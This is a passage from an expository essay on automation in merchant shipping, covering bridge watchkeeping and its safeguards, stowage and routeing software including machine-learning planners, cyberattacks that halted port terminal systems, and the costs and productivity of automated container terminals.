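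The ship also had enough crew, with three watch officers who each worked four hours on and eight off, and two lookouts with the second officer. The investigators ruled out fatigue. The officers had hours to act, a working second positioning system and full control of the steering, so they could have corrected the course at any time if they had known it was wrong. Their responsibility was therefore not nominal in the sense defined earlier. Competition had not taken away their control, and a larger crew with the same habits might well have run aground too.

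### Trials with one person on the bridge at night

Parts of the industry were trying to do without lookouts at the time the Royal Majesty was sailing with two. The international convention on training and watchkeeping, known as STCW, lets the officer be the only lookout in daylight under certain conditions, but requires a second person at night. The code, as reproduced by the National Maritime Center, also bars lookouts from having other duties that could interfere with the task.

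One-person watchkeeping was meant to save money by cutting the bridge watch to a single officer. Classification societies, which certify that ships meet technical standards, wrote rules for bridges laid out for one officer. Germanischer Lloyd in Germany published its rules in 1991, after five years' experience with advanced navigation equipment from the German "Ship of the Future" programme. Lloyd's Register in Britain revised its own after a three-year project involving nine European companies. According to the NTSB, that project aimed to improve safety and to make European merchant ships more competitive by using technology to reduce the number of people on the bridge.

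From 1991, the IMO allowed trials in which a lone officer kept watch at night. About thirty ships took part in the first trials, and the results indicated that this was "at least" as safe as the usual arrangement, according to AJOT's *Shipowners call for repeal of MSC Circ.733 prohibiting solo night watch trials*. The article reproduces the views of Groke Technologies, a Finnish company that sells electronic lookout equipment. Even if its summary is fair, thirty ships are too few to show much about rare disasters. At the 1988 loss rate of 0.32% a year, a group that size would lose one ship in about ten years.

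The trials ended because governments objected, although the dates are unclear. MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues* reports that the IMO dropped the trials under pressure from several member states, then let them resume until the end of 1997. AJOT dates the circular against them to June 1996. Neither source suggests that bad results were the reason.

The Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, have revived the proposal. They asked the IMO to withdraw the ban, arguing that new sensors may detect other ships better than people do. Dutch shipowners add that a crew member freed from the night watch could work during the day and relieve the others. An IMO sub-committee was due to consider the request in February 2025. DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)* (2025) reports that the meeting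 agreed to apply the existing STCW rule on trials to autonomous ships, but it records no decision on lone lookouts.

So the rules still required a second person on the bridge at night, but some operators had in effect adopted the lone watch without permission. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) complained in its *Safety Digest* (2005) that the extra lookout had been missing in "virtually every collision we investigate". After the loss of a container ship in British waters, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) also had to remind ships of the rule.

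### Two officers and a record of their rest

Fatigue makes a lone watch more dangerous. MAIB's *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004) examined collisions, near collisions, groundings and contacts from 1994 to 2003 and recommended that Britain take the problem of tired watchkeepers to the IMO. The ships of most concern were those where only the master and a chief officer shared the watches, working six hours on and six off.

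The coastal ship Danio worked this way, and its chief officer also supervised cargo work in port. After the ship had an accident, MAIB called the workload typical of many vessels trading around European coasts. The Jambo, which also had two officers, ran aground off Scotland. Specialists who studied its chief officer's hours found that his last chance of a full night's sleep had come four nights before the grounding. Professional Mariner's *Sinking off Scotland leads to questions about watch system* reports that they blamed the constant switching between night work at sea and day work in port.

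Two officers who alternate six-hour watches each spend 84 hours a week on the bridge and have 84 hours off. International rules require at least 77 hours of rest in any seven days. That leaves seven hours a week, or one hour a day, for all other work, including cargo, paperwork and safety drills. An officer who also spends one long day supervising cargo gets less rest than the rules require, and must either record the violation or falsify the record.

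Some crews falsify their records. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) lists falsified records of rest, logbooks and watch schedules among the factors shared by a group of accidents, and says the purpose was to avoid penalties from the company or from inspectors in port. It also found crews at or near the legal minimum size that could not cover all the work aboard. MAIB does not say how common falsification is across the fleet, and accident investigations could not show that. But the finding weakens any argument that compliant records prove crews are rested.

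*Fatigue at sea*, a study of watchkeepers that included interviews with Swedish shipping companies, suggests that asking people how tired they feel is not much better. Its non-Swedish participants rated themselves less sleepy than the Swedes did but reacted more slowly after a night watch. The study advised against working more than two six-hour watches in a day and recommended keeping two people on the bridge at all times, which would be hard with only two officers. Most of the companies did not think fatigue was a problem in normal conditions, but all of them would install equipment to monitor it if their insurance premiums fell by, say, 30%.

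An extra officer would ease the schedule, but small coastal ships have the strongest commercial reason to limit crew size, and flag states let them sail with two officers. Competition is therefore a likely cause of the two-officer system, but this isn't proven, because a shortage of officers would have the same effect.

### What a watch alarm can detect

Regulators responded to watchkeepers falling asleep by requiring another automatic system, the bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS), first mandated in June 2009. If it detects no activity within a set interval, it sounds an alarm on the bridge and then alerts other people aboard.

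The alarm works well when an officer has fallen asleep or collapsed, but it cannot detect whether an officer who is awake is looking at the sea, the radar or a phone. On some ships the officer resets it by pressing a button, and on others a motion sensor or the use of bridge equipment resets it automatically. Automatic resets are less annoying but are weaker evidence of attention, since a distracted officer could trigger the motion sensor by pacing. Even with a working alarm, a ship doing 20 knots covers four nautical miles between resets if the interval is twelve minutes.

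It would have done nothing for the Royal Majesty, where the second officer was awake, talking to the master and adjusting the radar.

The crew can also turn the alarm off. On the Danio, MAIB found that a working alarm was permanently switched off and no lookout was posted, and the company's audits had missed both. In the years after June 2009, MAIB completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts. MAIB reported that in 20 of them the officer was alone at night or in poor visibility, or the alarm was off, or both. Crews often saw the alarm as a nuisance and kept its key or code on the bridge, where anyone could use it. Many ships' voyage recorders did not log whether the alarm was on, so inspectors could not check afterwards.

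That is about one investigation in four. The added risk to these ships can't be calculated from that share, because nobody knows how many ships sail in the same way without an accident. But the accidents show that a compulsory safeguard can be missing when it is needed. MAIB was still asking owners to check their alarms after a fishing vessel ran aground in June 2025.

### From paper charts to ECDIS

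ECDIS, the computer chart that most large ships had to adopt between 2012 and 2018, ended the routine of plotting the ship's position every hour. It shows the ship moving across the chart, whereas a paper chart showed only the last position somebody had marked. It can also warn the officer of shallow water ahead.

Officers had guarded against errors by checking the ship's position against a second source, such as a landmark, a depth reading or another radio system, and they can do that with a paper or an electronic chart. On the Royal Majesty, plotting by hand no longer provided this check, because officers were copying the coordinates from the GPS. The usual worry about electronic charts is that officers lose the habit of checking the position for themselves, and the charts do make it easier to forget, because the position is always displayed and always looks exact. Their depth warnings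 also depend on somebody choosing sensible limits, which nobody had done for the Royal Majesty's depth alarm.

In September 2021, MAIB and its Danish counterpart published a joint study of how users see ECDIS. MAIB later listed ECDIS use, fatigue and alcohol among the other factors in its group of 20 accidents.

Training has lagged behind the equipment. In 1997 the NTSB called the international standards for training on integrated bridges inadequate. In 2025 the IMO's review of the STCW convention listed more than 500 gaps, including outdated training, and DNV gives 2031 as the target for finishing the revision. The standard ECDIS course needs rewriting because the IMO has changed the performance standards for the equipment, according to *Report on HTW-11* (Bisen, 2025), an Indian government account of the IMO meeting. The IMO expects to approve the new course in 2027, according to its *Sub-Committee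 on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)* (2025). Bainbridge advised spending more on training as systems became more reliable, but there is little sign of that here.

### Has automation prevented more accidents than it caused?

Satellite positioning probably made navigation safer, though the evidence is limited because investigators write reports about groundings that happen, not those that a satellite position prevents. The Royal Majesty's GPS was accurate to about 100 metres when it worked, while an officer relying on the stars could not have fixed the ship's position under a cloudy sky. The ship had also sailed safely with the receiver for about three years before one cable failed.

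Accident figures do not settle the matter. The fall in ship losses up to 1988 had too many possible causes to isolate one. A MAIB report, summarised by the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025), found that collisions and groundings of merchant vessels "showed no sign of reducing" in 2024. That remark concerns British investigations and is not a worldwide rate, and traffic and reporting may also have changed.

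The objection also fails to account for the nights when an officer noticed that a position looked wrong and corrected it, which accident reports do not count. If such corrections are common, removing officers or leaving them bored will weaken a safeguard whose value no one has measured. Riviera (2025) reports that MAIB's investigations keep finding lone watchkeepers who have lost interest and grown tired from constant monitoring instead of actively navigating the ship.

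The objection does not really answer Bainbridge, because automation can be a net benefit and still leave its supervisor unprepared. More automation might have saved the Royal Majesty. The NTSB calculated that the depth alarm, on its usual setting, could have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in a system that never failed. It proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development, but somebody would then have to notice when the automatic supervisor failed.

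## Planning by software becomes universal, 1990 to 2026

In 1990 the average container ship had room for about 1,000 TEU, and a planner could lay out its cargo with coloured pencils on a drawing of the ship. The largest ships now hold about 24 times as much. Software works out where each ship's containers go, which berth and cranes the ship gets in port, and what course and speed it should keep between ports.

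### Six boxes and two ports

A stowage plan gives each container a position on the ship. A very small ship might have three stacks side by side, each two boxes high. It carries two heavy boxes (28 tonnes each) for the first port, A, and four light ones (10 tonnes each) for the second port, B. The crane can lift only the top box of a stack. Heavy boxes should not sit on light ones, and the left and right stacks should weigh the same so that the ship stays upright.

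| Plan | Left stack (bottom, top) | Centre stack (bottom, top) | Right stack (bottom, top) | Crane moves at A | Crane moves at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | B, B | A, B | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | B, A | B, B | B, A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | B, B | A, A | B, B | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A planner who thinks only about weight might choose plan 1. At port A the crane then has to lift two B boxes out of the way, unload the two A boxes and put the B boxes back. Planners call this restowing, and two restows take four extra moves. Plan 2 avoids restowing but puts heavy boxes on light ones, which strains the fastenings when the ship rolls. Plan 3 satisfies all the rules but raises the cargo's centre of gravity by about half a metre compared with plan 1. Whether that is acceptable depends on how stable the ship already is.

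If one of the B boxes is refrigerated and the only power socket is at the bottom of the centre stack, plan 3 no longer works, and no other plan obeys every rule. The planner can either put both A boxes in the left stack and pump ballast water to the right side to level the ship, or go back to plan 1 and pay for the extra moves.

### Why a large ship needs software

Real ships have many more rules, which van Twiller, Sivertsen and colleagues (2023) set out in detail in *Literature Survey on the Container Stowage Planning Problem*. Some dangerous goods must be kept apart, and refrigerated boxes, whose machinery can spark, must stay away from most dangerous goods. A ship may capsize if its weight sits too high, but if the weight sits too low, the ship rolls back so sharply that the rods holding the deck stacks can fail. The limits on those rods alone can leave one or more top layers empty, which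 wastes more than 5% of the ship's capacity. Steel hatch covers separate the boxes on deck from those in the hold, so to reach one box in the hold, the crane must first clear everything on the cover above it.

The plan also affects how many cranes can work at once, because cranes are too wide for two to serve neighbouring bays (the sections into which a ship is divided along its length) at the same time. If a ship needs 1,200 moves and the busiest pair of neighbouring bays accounts for 300 of them, at most four cranes can work without one standing idle, and a fifth would not get the ship out any sooner.

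Six different boxes can fill six slots in 720 ways. A ship of 20,000 TEU can carry 10,000 forty-foot boxes, and the number of ways to arrange them has 35,660 digits. Treating boxes for the same port as interchangeable reduces the number, but with ten ports and 1,000 boxes for each, it still has nearly 10,000 digits.

Stowage is hard to plan partly because there are so many possible arrangements, but also because nobody knows a shortcut like the ones for sorting. A computer can alphabetise a list of 10,000 names in an instant, even though the names can be in just as many orders. Avriel and colleagues proved in 2000 that minimising the number of blocked boxes is "NP-hard", which means that no known method is sure to find the best plan without the computing time growing explosively with the size of the ship.

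Planning software therefore looks for a good plan instead of the best one, usually in two steps. It first makes a master plan for the whole voyage by sorting the boxes into groups by port, type and weight class, and assigning each group to a block, the space above or below one hatch cover. It then places individual boxes within each block. Planners often reserve a block for a single port, so that no box in it can trap a box bound for an earlier port. They also give the matching blocks on the left and right sides to the same port, so that the ship empties evenly. Plan 3 above is a small example.

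### The yard, the berth and the cranes

Boxes can also be trapped under others in a terminal's yard, where the planner knows less about the order in which they will leave. Export boxes are easier because the terminal operating system can group them by ship, port and weight, so that those that belong at the bottom of the ship come out first. An import box leaves when its truck arrives, and if it is at the bottom of a stack of five, a crane must first move the other four. Truck appointments make arrivals easier to predict. The Port of Virginia introduced them together with automated gates, and according to the port's own analysis, which GAO cites, the shorter truck visits helped to cut emissions by at least 20% between 2017 and 2022.

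The berth planner needs a stretch of quay that is long and deep enough for the ship, free at the right time and preferably close to the boxes the ship will load. Each quay crane needs trucks to feed it and, typically, one and a half yard cranes to support it (Weerasinghe, Perera and Kießner, 2022, *Planning decision alterations and container terminal efficiency*). If a yard crane falls behind, the quay crane and the ship have to wait.

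The terminal operating system records where every box is. It sends each driver the next job on a screen in the cab and updates the record when the driver confirms the move. This is supervisory control, because nobody approves each job. A few planners watch progress and change the plan when something goes wrong. Port Technology's *Training container planners in South African ports* argues that planners can manage thousands of moves that affect one another only with such a system, but that the result still depends on how well the planner understands the terminal.

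### Course, speed and arrival time

Weather-routeing software starts with a forecast of wind, waves and currents and an estimate of the fuel the ship burns at each speed in each kind of sea. It lays a grid over the ocean, calculates the time and fuel for each leg between neighbouring points, and searches for the route that uses the least fuel while avoiding dangerous weather and arriving on time. It repeats the search when a new forecast comes in.

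The arrival time often matters more than the course. As a rule of thumb, a ship's fuel use per hour rises with the cube of its speed, so fuel per mile rises with the square. A crossing of 5,760 nautical miles lasts 288 hours at 20 knots. At 18 knots it lasts 320 hours and burns 19% less fuel. If the berth will not be free until hour 320, a ship sailing at 20 knots burns the extra fuel and then waits at anchor for 32 hours. The crew can slow down only if the port gives them a reliable berthing time early enough. Hapag-Lloyd joined a "just-in-time" initiative in early 2022 to standardise this communication, according to the Port of Hamburg Magazine (2022).

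The 19% figure was calculated, not measured. Savings are hard to measure because a ship sails each voyage only once, so the fuel it would have burned on another route has to be estimated with a model. Whoever chooses the comparison route strongly influences the result, so a supplier's own figures deserve some suspicion.

The evidence for savings in port is not much better. GAO found too few studies published since 2018 on the effects of port automation to draw broad conclusions, and the data it asked for were not available. Its evidence came from interviews, in which most of the ports, operators and other organisations said that process automation had improved terminals' performance.

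### Machine learning in stowage and routeing

Since 2019, Hapag-Lloyd has used a stowage program called Sonata, which uses machine learning to propose one or more plans. By December 2022 it covered almost half of the line's 253 ships. The company says a plan for a ship of more than 20,000 TEU calling at several ports used to take 16 hours to prepare and now takes no more than 40 minutes, but it gives no figure for restows avoided or fuel saved.

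*AI2STOW* (van Twiller, Grbic and Jensen, 2025) describes a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The program builds a master plan step by step, assigning groups of boxes to parts of the ship before the cargo at later ports is known. Training rewards it for cargo revenue and penalises it for blocked hatches and uneven crane work. One component rules out moves that would break the paired-block pattern, and another adjusts each proposal towards meeting the limits on capacity and stability. On simulated voyages of a realistic large ship, the program produced better plans than the older methods in the comparison and needed less computing time.

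Those voyages came from a model of demand rather than a shipping line's records, a common weakness in the field. The 2023 survey found only 54 key studies in the 67 years since the first container ship sailed, and few if any included even the minimum set of rules its authors considered realistic. Some routeing services use machine learning to estimate fuel use from a ship's own records, because a ship with weed on its hull burns more fuel than its builder's figures.

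### Why large ports and shipping lines gave up paper

Ship size made software a practical necessity. Competition helped make ships bigger, because a large ship carries each box more cheaply, but a monopolist with a 24,000 TEU ship would need planning software just as much.

Software was also cheap to adopt. GAO explains that terminals usually start with simple process automation, such as automated gates, because it can use existing infrastructure and rarely needs much capital. Automated cranes and vehicles require a much larger investment, and a few US ports and operators told GAO that recovering the cost could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment would be near the end of its working life. The low price of software lets a terminal copy a rival's quickly, so neither keeps an advantage for long.

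Terminals also adopted planning software because the companies they dealt with exchanged data electronically. A shipping line sends the stowage plan as a file in a standard format, BAPLIE, and the next terminal uses it to find out where each box is on the ship. *Stowage plan* (2023), from DCSA, an association of container lines, treats "BAPLIE" as another name for the plan. A terminal that could not read the file would have to retype thousands of entries for every large ship. Eight of the ten largest US ports also have a port community system, a shared platform through which terminals, lines and truckers exchange data on containers. The need for compatibility would put pressure on even a terminal with no competitor for a thousand miles.

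The law also pushed shipping lines toward software. Since the early 2000s, US customs has required them to declare the contents of containers 24 hours before loading them abroad. An IMO convention has required governments to exchange ship and cargo data electronically since 2019, and through a single national portal since January 2024. A line that kept its cargo records on paper would have trouble complying, however good its service.

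Fuel is where competition matters most directly. Van Twiller, Grbic and Jensen describe a business with low prices and often slim margins, in which a line that burns less fuel can charge less than its rivals. (It would save the money without rivals too.)

The spread of planning software is therefore weak support for the claim that manual operation loses business. Much of that spread would have happened in an industry with little competition. It is also weak evidence about cranes, because two companies' computers can exchange files whether or not a person drives the crane, and customs offices do not ask whether one does.

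### What the planner still decides

Formally, people are involved in stowage planning at three stages. North Club's *Teamwork makes the dream work!* (2020), guidance from a ship insurer, describes the usual sequence. A central planner at the shipping line prepares a first plan from the list of boxes. The ship's master or an officer checks it against the ship's own limits and asks for changes. The terminal's planner uses it to organise the yard and settles any late changes with the ship. According to HHLA's *Ship planners*, planners at the Hamburg terminal company go aboard to discuss each finished plan with the first officer. Marine Link reports that Hapag-Lloyd's central planners in Hamburg all hold a master's licence, and the one it interviewed had been responsible for cargo at sea as a chief mate.

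Much of the planners' work is dealing with exceptions. They usually learn how many boxes to load only several hours before the ship arrives. Customers pay nothing for failing to deliver a box they have booked, so some boxes never arrive. A strike or congestion can make a ship skip a port, and the boxes for that port then have to go somewhere else.

Weerasinghe and colleagues measured how far operations departed from the plan at one Asian terminal, which had three berths and 17 quay cranes and was running at more than twice its design capacity. In an average hour, the number of moves differed from the plan by 3.88%. Over a 12-hour shift the difference was only 1.5%, because a shortfall in one hour was partly made up in another. These percentages probably understate the planners' work, since swapping one box for another changes the plan without changing the number of moves. In the study's simulation,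 an hour of quay crane breakdown increased the ship planner's changes to the plan by 63% and the yard planner's by 50%.

The terminal still fell 97 moves short per shift. Weerasinghe and colleagues warn that shipping lines might take their ships elsewhere if the shortfalls continue. This is a plausible form of competitive pressure, but they do not report a line that left.

Three people can check a plan and all miss a mistake. The container ship Ever Smart lost at least 42 containers overboard, and investigators found that some stacks were too heavy for the ship's stability condition. The fault was visible in the ship's loading computer and in the final plan. North Club asks why none of the three parties had noticed, and mentions that errors can occur because a central planner may be working on several ships at once. Software that cuts a 16-hour job to 40 minutes allows a line to give each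 planner more ships, which could make the approval a formality. North Club's account does not show that this happened on the Ever Smart.

In 2022 Hapag-Lloyd's representative said that fully automatic stowage was 30 to 50 years away at the earliest. AI has improved so much since then that this estimate looks far too long, at least for producing a plan rather than approving one. *Navigating Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping* (2025), another paper on reinforcement learning for stowage, calls human judgment essential for stability and dangerous cargo, and recommends that planners be able to challenge what the software proposes.

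### When the software stops

If people can still plan by hand, a software failure should slow a port without closing it. Cyberattacks have tested this several times since 2017.

In June 2017 the malicious program NotPetya wiped computers throughout Maersk, then the world's largest container line. Its staff reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. SecurityWeek reports, from a talk by the company's chairman, that employees handled 80% of the normal volume by hand in the meantime, and that the attack cost $250 million to $300 million. The 80% figure is rough, and Supply Chain Dive's report of a 20% drop in volume does not independently confirm it, because it relies on the same chairman at the same event. The recovery also depended on an undamaged copy of the directory that controlled access to the network, found by luck in Lagos, and on 10,000 outside staff who came to help, according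 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). Customers do not seem to have left in large numbers, since Maersk's *Annual Report 2017* (2018) shows revenue up 13% for the year.

At 6:30 on the morning of 4 July 2023, ransomware stopped the system that ran all five container terminals and their shared gate at the port of Nagoya, Japan. The transport ministry's *コンテナターミナルにおける情報セキュリティ対策等検討委員会の設置と進捗* (2023) gives the timeline. The terminals closed their gates to trucks, but crews went on loading and unloading ships from paper lists. The attack disrupted the schedules of 37 ships and delayed an estimated 20,000 containers. Ikemitsu (2023), a ministry official, reports that it took 59 hours and 45 minutes for every terminal to reopen and that four Toyota parts sites had to pause.

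The quay and the gate probably differed because a ship's cargo is one long list that a crew can work through in order, while each truck driver wants one particular box out of thousands, and the record of where it stood was in the computer. Working on paper also created a backlog of data. The system was running again by 7:30 on 6 July, but the gates began to reopen only after three that afternoon, once staff had entered the missing data. MLIT's interim review criticised the port for having no procedure for a system failure, so the people on the quay had evidently improvised. According to the Cabinet Secretariat, the government then decided to require port companies to submit details of their terminal operating systems and security for official review.

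DP World Australia had a similar experience that November. After detecting a breach, it disconnected its systems from the internet and suspended operations for three days in Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and Fremantle. *DP World Australia Back Online After Cyber Incident* (Jose, 2023) reports that the company handles about 40% of the goods entering and leaving Australia. A company director said containers could still be unloaded from ships, according to The Record's *Australian ports operator recovering after major cyber incident*, so the stoppage was mainly on the landward side.

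Some attacks on ports do not disrupt the movement of cargo. In November 2026 an attack cut off the computers, internet and electricity in the port authority's offices at Santos in Brazil. *Porto de Santos* (Jeronymo, 2026) reports the authority's statement that ships and trucks kept moving under contingency procedures, but *Porto de Santos diz que recuperou 70% de cópias de arquivos* (C-Level Folha, 2026) describes slower loading and unloading. *Port of Rotterdam investigating theft of employee data* (Greig, 2026) reports that a breach at Rotterdam exposed employees' data but did not affect shipping.

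The attack on Transnet, South Africa's state-owned port operator, did much more damage. On Friday 4 December 2026 its staff found malicious software aimed at Navis, the terminal operating system, and took the system offline. Work at the affected container terminals stopped over the weekend, according to ABC News' *South Africa's ports operator races to restore container terminal operations after cyberattack* (2026). On Sunday, Transnet invoked force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company from obligations it cannot meet because of events beyond its control. *South Africa port operator declares Force Majeure after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reports that Transnet gave priority to refrigerated containers as it recovered. By 8 December its container terminals in Durban, Cape Town, Ngqura and Port Elizabeth were handling ships again at about 70% of capacity, with four days of cargo to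 clear, according to Gibson's *Transnet Port Terminals resumes container operations* (2026).

After a ransomware attack in July 2021, Transnet's terminals processed cargo by hand, but when they lost their system again in 2026, they stopped. Managers who expect the system back in two or three days may prefer to wait, because every box that moves without a record has to be found and entered later. The stoppage is therefore not clear evidence that the staff had lost the skill of working by hand since 2021, which Bainbridge's argument would predict.

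Ports have fallen back on manual working for days at a time, at reduced volume, and it has worked better on the quay than at the gate. None of these cases shows that people could plan a port's full traffic by hand for months. *Inside the Transnet hack* (Munks, 2026) reports that one terminal in Durban, run by an independent operator, avoided the worst of the December attack. For some cargo owners, that terminal may have been a better fallback than paper.

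## Automated cranes and the test of whether manual terminals lose, 1993 to 2026

A terminal can install planning software in an existing office, but it may have to rebuild its yard to install driverless cranes. According to the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024), Rotterdam introduced the world's first automated cargo-handling equipment in 1993. More than thirty years later, about nine in ten of the world's main terminals work without it. If manual terminals generally lose business to automated ones, the losses should be visible by now.

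### From the quay to the gate

The Rotterdam terminal kept drivers in the cabs of its ship-to-shore cranes but automated the transport and stacking of containers. A crane lowered an import container onto an automated guided vehicle, a flat driverless platform that steered by detecting markers in the pavement. The vehicle took the container to the yard. There, an automatic stacking crane, a steel frame that runs on rails and straddles a block of containers several rows wide, lifted it off and put it in the slot that the terminal operating system had assigned.

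At many later terminals the blocks stand at right angles to the quay. Guided vehicles deliver containers at the water end and road trucks collect them at the land end, so truck drivers never enter the area where driverless vehicles move. When no ship or truck is waiting, the stacking crane rearranges the block, for example by moving the next day's exports towards the water or digging out an import container whose truck is due in the morning.

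Stacking is the easiest part to automate because the crane runs on rails, nobody walks in the block, and each container is where the software last put it. Quay cranes are harder to automate because a ship moves at its moorings and its cargo may have shifted at sea. As of 2021, no terminal had completely automated its quay cranes, according to the German shipping magazine Hansa. Dockworkers still secure the containers on deck by hand.

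Yangshan Phase IV, a very large automated terminal in Shanghai, has 29 quay cranes, 155 guided vehicles and 121 stacking cranes, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port Phase IV boasts world-class efficiency* (2026). That is about five vehicles and four stacking cranes for each quay crane. Driverless vehicles and ordinary trucks use different levels of the site.

### Directing the traffic

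A quay crane cannot put down a container until a guided vehicle is underneath, so a traffic jam in the yard soon delays the ship. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Coordination of Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles in Automated Container Terminals*, describe one way to prevent jams. Their software allows only one vehicle at a time at each point where two paths cross or merge, and it keeps a timeline of reservations for each point. When a vehicle gets a job, the software looks for a route on which each point will be free when the vehicle reaches it, then reserves those points. It leaves a longer safety gap between reservations when two vehicles cross paths than when one follows another.

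The order in which vehicles cross a junction also affects delay. In one example, four vehicles approach in two lanes. The last one clears the junction after 24 seconds if they cross in order of arrival, which alternates the lanes, and after 19 seconds if the two vehicles in each lane cross together. Li and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to choose the size of these groups, and in simulation it cut the average delay across the road network by up to 27.6% compared with fixed rules. The simulation assumed perfect communication and left out breakdowns and human takeovers, so the reduction would probably be smaller at a working terminal.

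### What stops the machines

Terminal operators use the term "exception" for anything that departs from the software's plan, and a person usually has to deal with it. The researcher Daniel Flaming told Marketplace (2025) that a container may arrive damaged or out of line after a rough crossing. Several people GAO interviewed said that rain or fog could obscure an automated crane's cameras when a driver in the cab might still see well enough to work.

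Suppose a stacking crane lowers its lifting frame onto a container with a bent corner fitting, and the frame will not lock on. The crane stops and alerts an operator, who looks through its cameras and tries again. If that fails, the terminal must halt the machines in the block before a mechanic can go in. Vehicles carrying containers for that block queue back to a junction, and a quay crane some distance away has no vehicle to load. At a manual terminal, the driver might have noticed the bent fitting, reported it and gone on to the next container.

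The World Bank's *The Container Port Performance Index 2020 to 2024* (2025) warns that a misread radio tag or a misaligned sensor can halt an automated terminal. Some of this trouble is avoidable. In a McKinsey survey, more than 60% of operators agreed that ports with many exceptions had probably automated their manual procedures without simplifying them first.

### Why operators automate

The strongest reason to automate is labour cost. In 2014 the Patrick terminal at Port Botany in Sydney introduced driverless straddle carriers (tall vehicles that pick up a container between their wheels). Within two years its workforce fell from 436 to 213, according to the UCLA Labor Center. The center also reports a claim by Shanghai port executives that automation at Yangshan cut labour costs by 70%. Some operators cannot save that much because union agreements set minimum crews. GAO heard that operators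 in some European countries automate because they can't find enough workers.

Land can matter as much as wages. Automatic stacking cranes can pack containers closer together than most manual equipment, which is valuable to a terminal confined between a city and the water. Nacht and Henry, in *Terminal Automation in Southern California*, calculate that the two automated terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach handled 44% more containers per acre than their conventional neighbours.

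Operators also want steady output. Machines don't tire or change shifts, and a shipping line may prefer a terminal that reliably takes 20 hours to handle a ship to one that takes between 15 and 25. The World Bank considers this consistency automation's main benefit and says that automation "does not magically double productivity". Running all night has limited benefit because truckers and warehouses often don't work at night, but the stacking cranes can use the time to sort containers for the morning.

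Automation plausibly makes terminals safer, because workers who are not in the yard cannot be hit by vehicles there. One operator told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month, some fatal, and had had none in the months since it adopted automated cranes. At the old rate, even two months without an injury would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the improvement was probably real. But this is one company's account of a short period, and the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found little robust data showing an overall improvement in safety.

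Auckland's automation project had a poor safety record. The port began automating in 2016, and output fell. The UCLA Labor Center reports that managers then set unrealistic targets, injuries rose, and three dockworkers died in the first four years. If that account is right, the project put more pressure on the people who still worked beside the driverless machines, although the machines did not kill anyone directly.

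Operators who have automated are mostly satisfied. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis surveyed senior managers of automated terminals and found that most of the benefits each operator expected had materialised, according to a 2023 summary by PortEconomics. Operators had underestimated some benefits, such as fewer labour disruptions and faster truck visits, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation*. The survey covered only terminals that had automated, and most managers are reluctant to report that a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars was a mistake.

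### Cheaper to run, slower at the quay

In 2017 McKinsey surveyed more than 40 people, mostly senior managers at ports, shipping companies and equipment suppliers, and it published the results in 2018. Respondents reported that automated terminals cost 15% to 35% less to operate than conventional ones but were 7% to 15% less productive. The return on capital at some automated ports was up to one percentage point below the industry norm of about 8%.

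A return of 7% is disappointing but not ruinous. McKinsey estimated that a new automated terminal would justify its cost if it cut operating expenses by 25%, or if it cut them by 10% and raised productivity by 30%. Some terminals were cutting expenses by at least 25%, but slower work offset part of the benefit. The survey collected opinions rather than measurements, but its participants included companies that sell automated equipment, so a bias against automation seems unlikely.

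The size of the productivity gap is much less certain. An executive of a global port operator told McKinsey that quay cranes made a little over 20 moves an hour at fully automated terminals and nearly 40 at many conventional ones. The credit-rating agency Moody's, as cited by the UCLA Labor Center, reported 25 to 30 moves an hour at automated terminals and 30 to 40 at conventional ones. The executive's figures imply a gap of about 40%, and the midpoints of Moody's ranges imply about 20%.

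Even the smaller gaps matter to a shipping line. Suppose a ship needs 3,000 moves and has five cranes working on it. At 37 moves an hour each, the cranes finish in about 16 hours. If they are 15% slower, they take 19 hours, and at 22 moves an hour they take 27. The terminal can add cranes, but only until they get in each other's way.

Later studies mostly agree with McKinsey. *Container Port Automation*, a 2021 report by the OECD's International Transport Forum, found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. According to Hansa's summary, a port's organisation, location and size influenced its performance more than automation did. PortNews' *Automation?* reports that CENIT, a Barcelona research centre, reached a similar conclusion in a study commissioned by two international dockworkers' federations. Two terminal operators told GAO that their automated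 equipment was unexpectedly still slower than conventional equipment after several years.

Another American operator, however, told GAO that automation had doubled its terminal's capacity and made it the most productive in the country, even though the new equipment broke down more often than the old. That terminal had also gone through a ten-year rebuild, so the cranes may not account for all of the gains.

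Part of the disagreement is over what "productive" means. A shipping line wants its ship back quickly, a port authority may care about containers per acre, and an employer about containers per hour of paid work.

| Measure | Automated terminals compared with manual ones | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall productivity | 7–15% lower | Industry survey, 2017 | McKinsey |
| Quay crane moves per hour | 25–30 against 30–40 | Some operators' experience | Moody's, cited by the UCLA Labor Center |
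| Operating costs | 15–35% lower | Industry survey, 2017 | McKinsey |
| Containers per acre | 44% higher | Los Angeles and Long Beach, 2020–2022 | Nacht and Henry |
| Containers per hour of dock labour | Up to twice as many | Los Angeles and Long Beach, pandemic period | Nacht and Henry |

Nacht and Henry describe the last result as processing containers "twice as fast", but their chart measures containers per hour of union labour. A terminal that handled the same number of containers with half the workforce would double that figure, even if ships left no sooner.

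### Three studies of Los Angeles and Long Beach

The neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach are the best place to test whether manual terminals lose to automated ones, because both kinds serve the same customers there. Long Beach Container Terminal and TraPac, in Los Angeles, automated in the mid-2010s. Three studies of the results have different conclusions.

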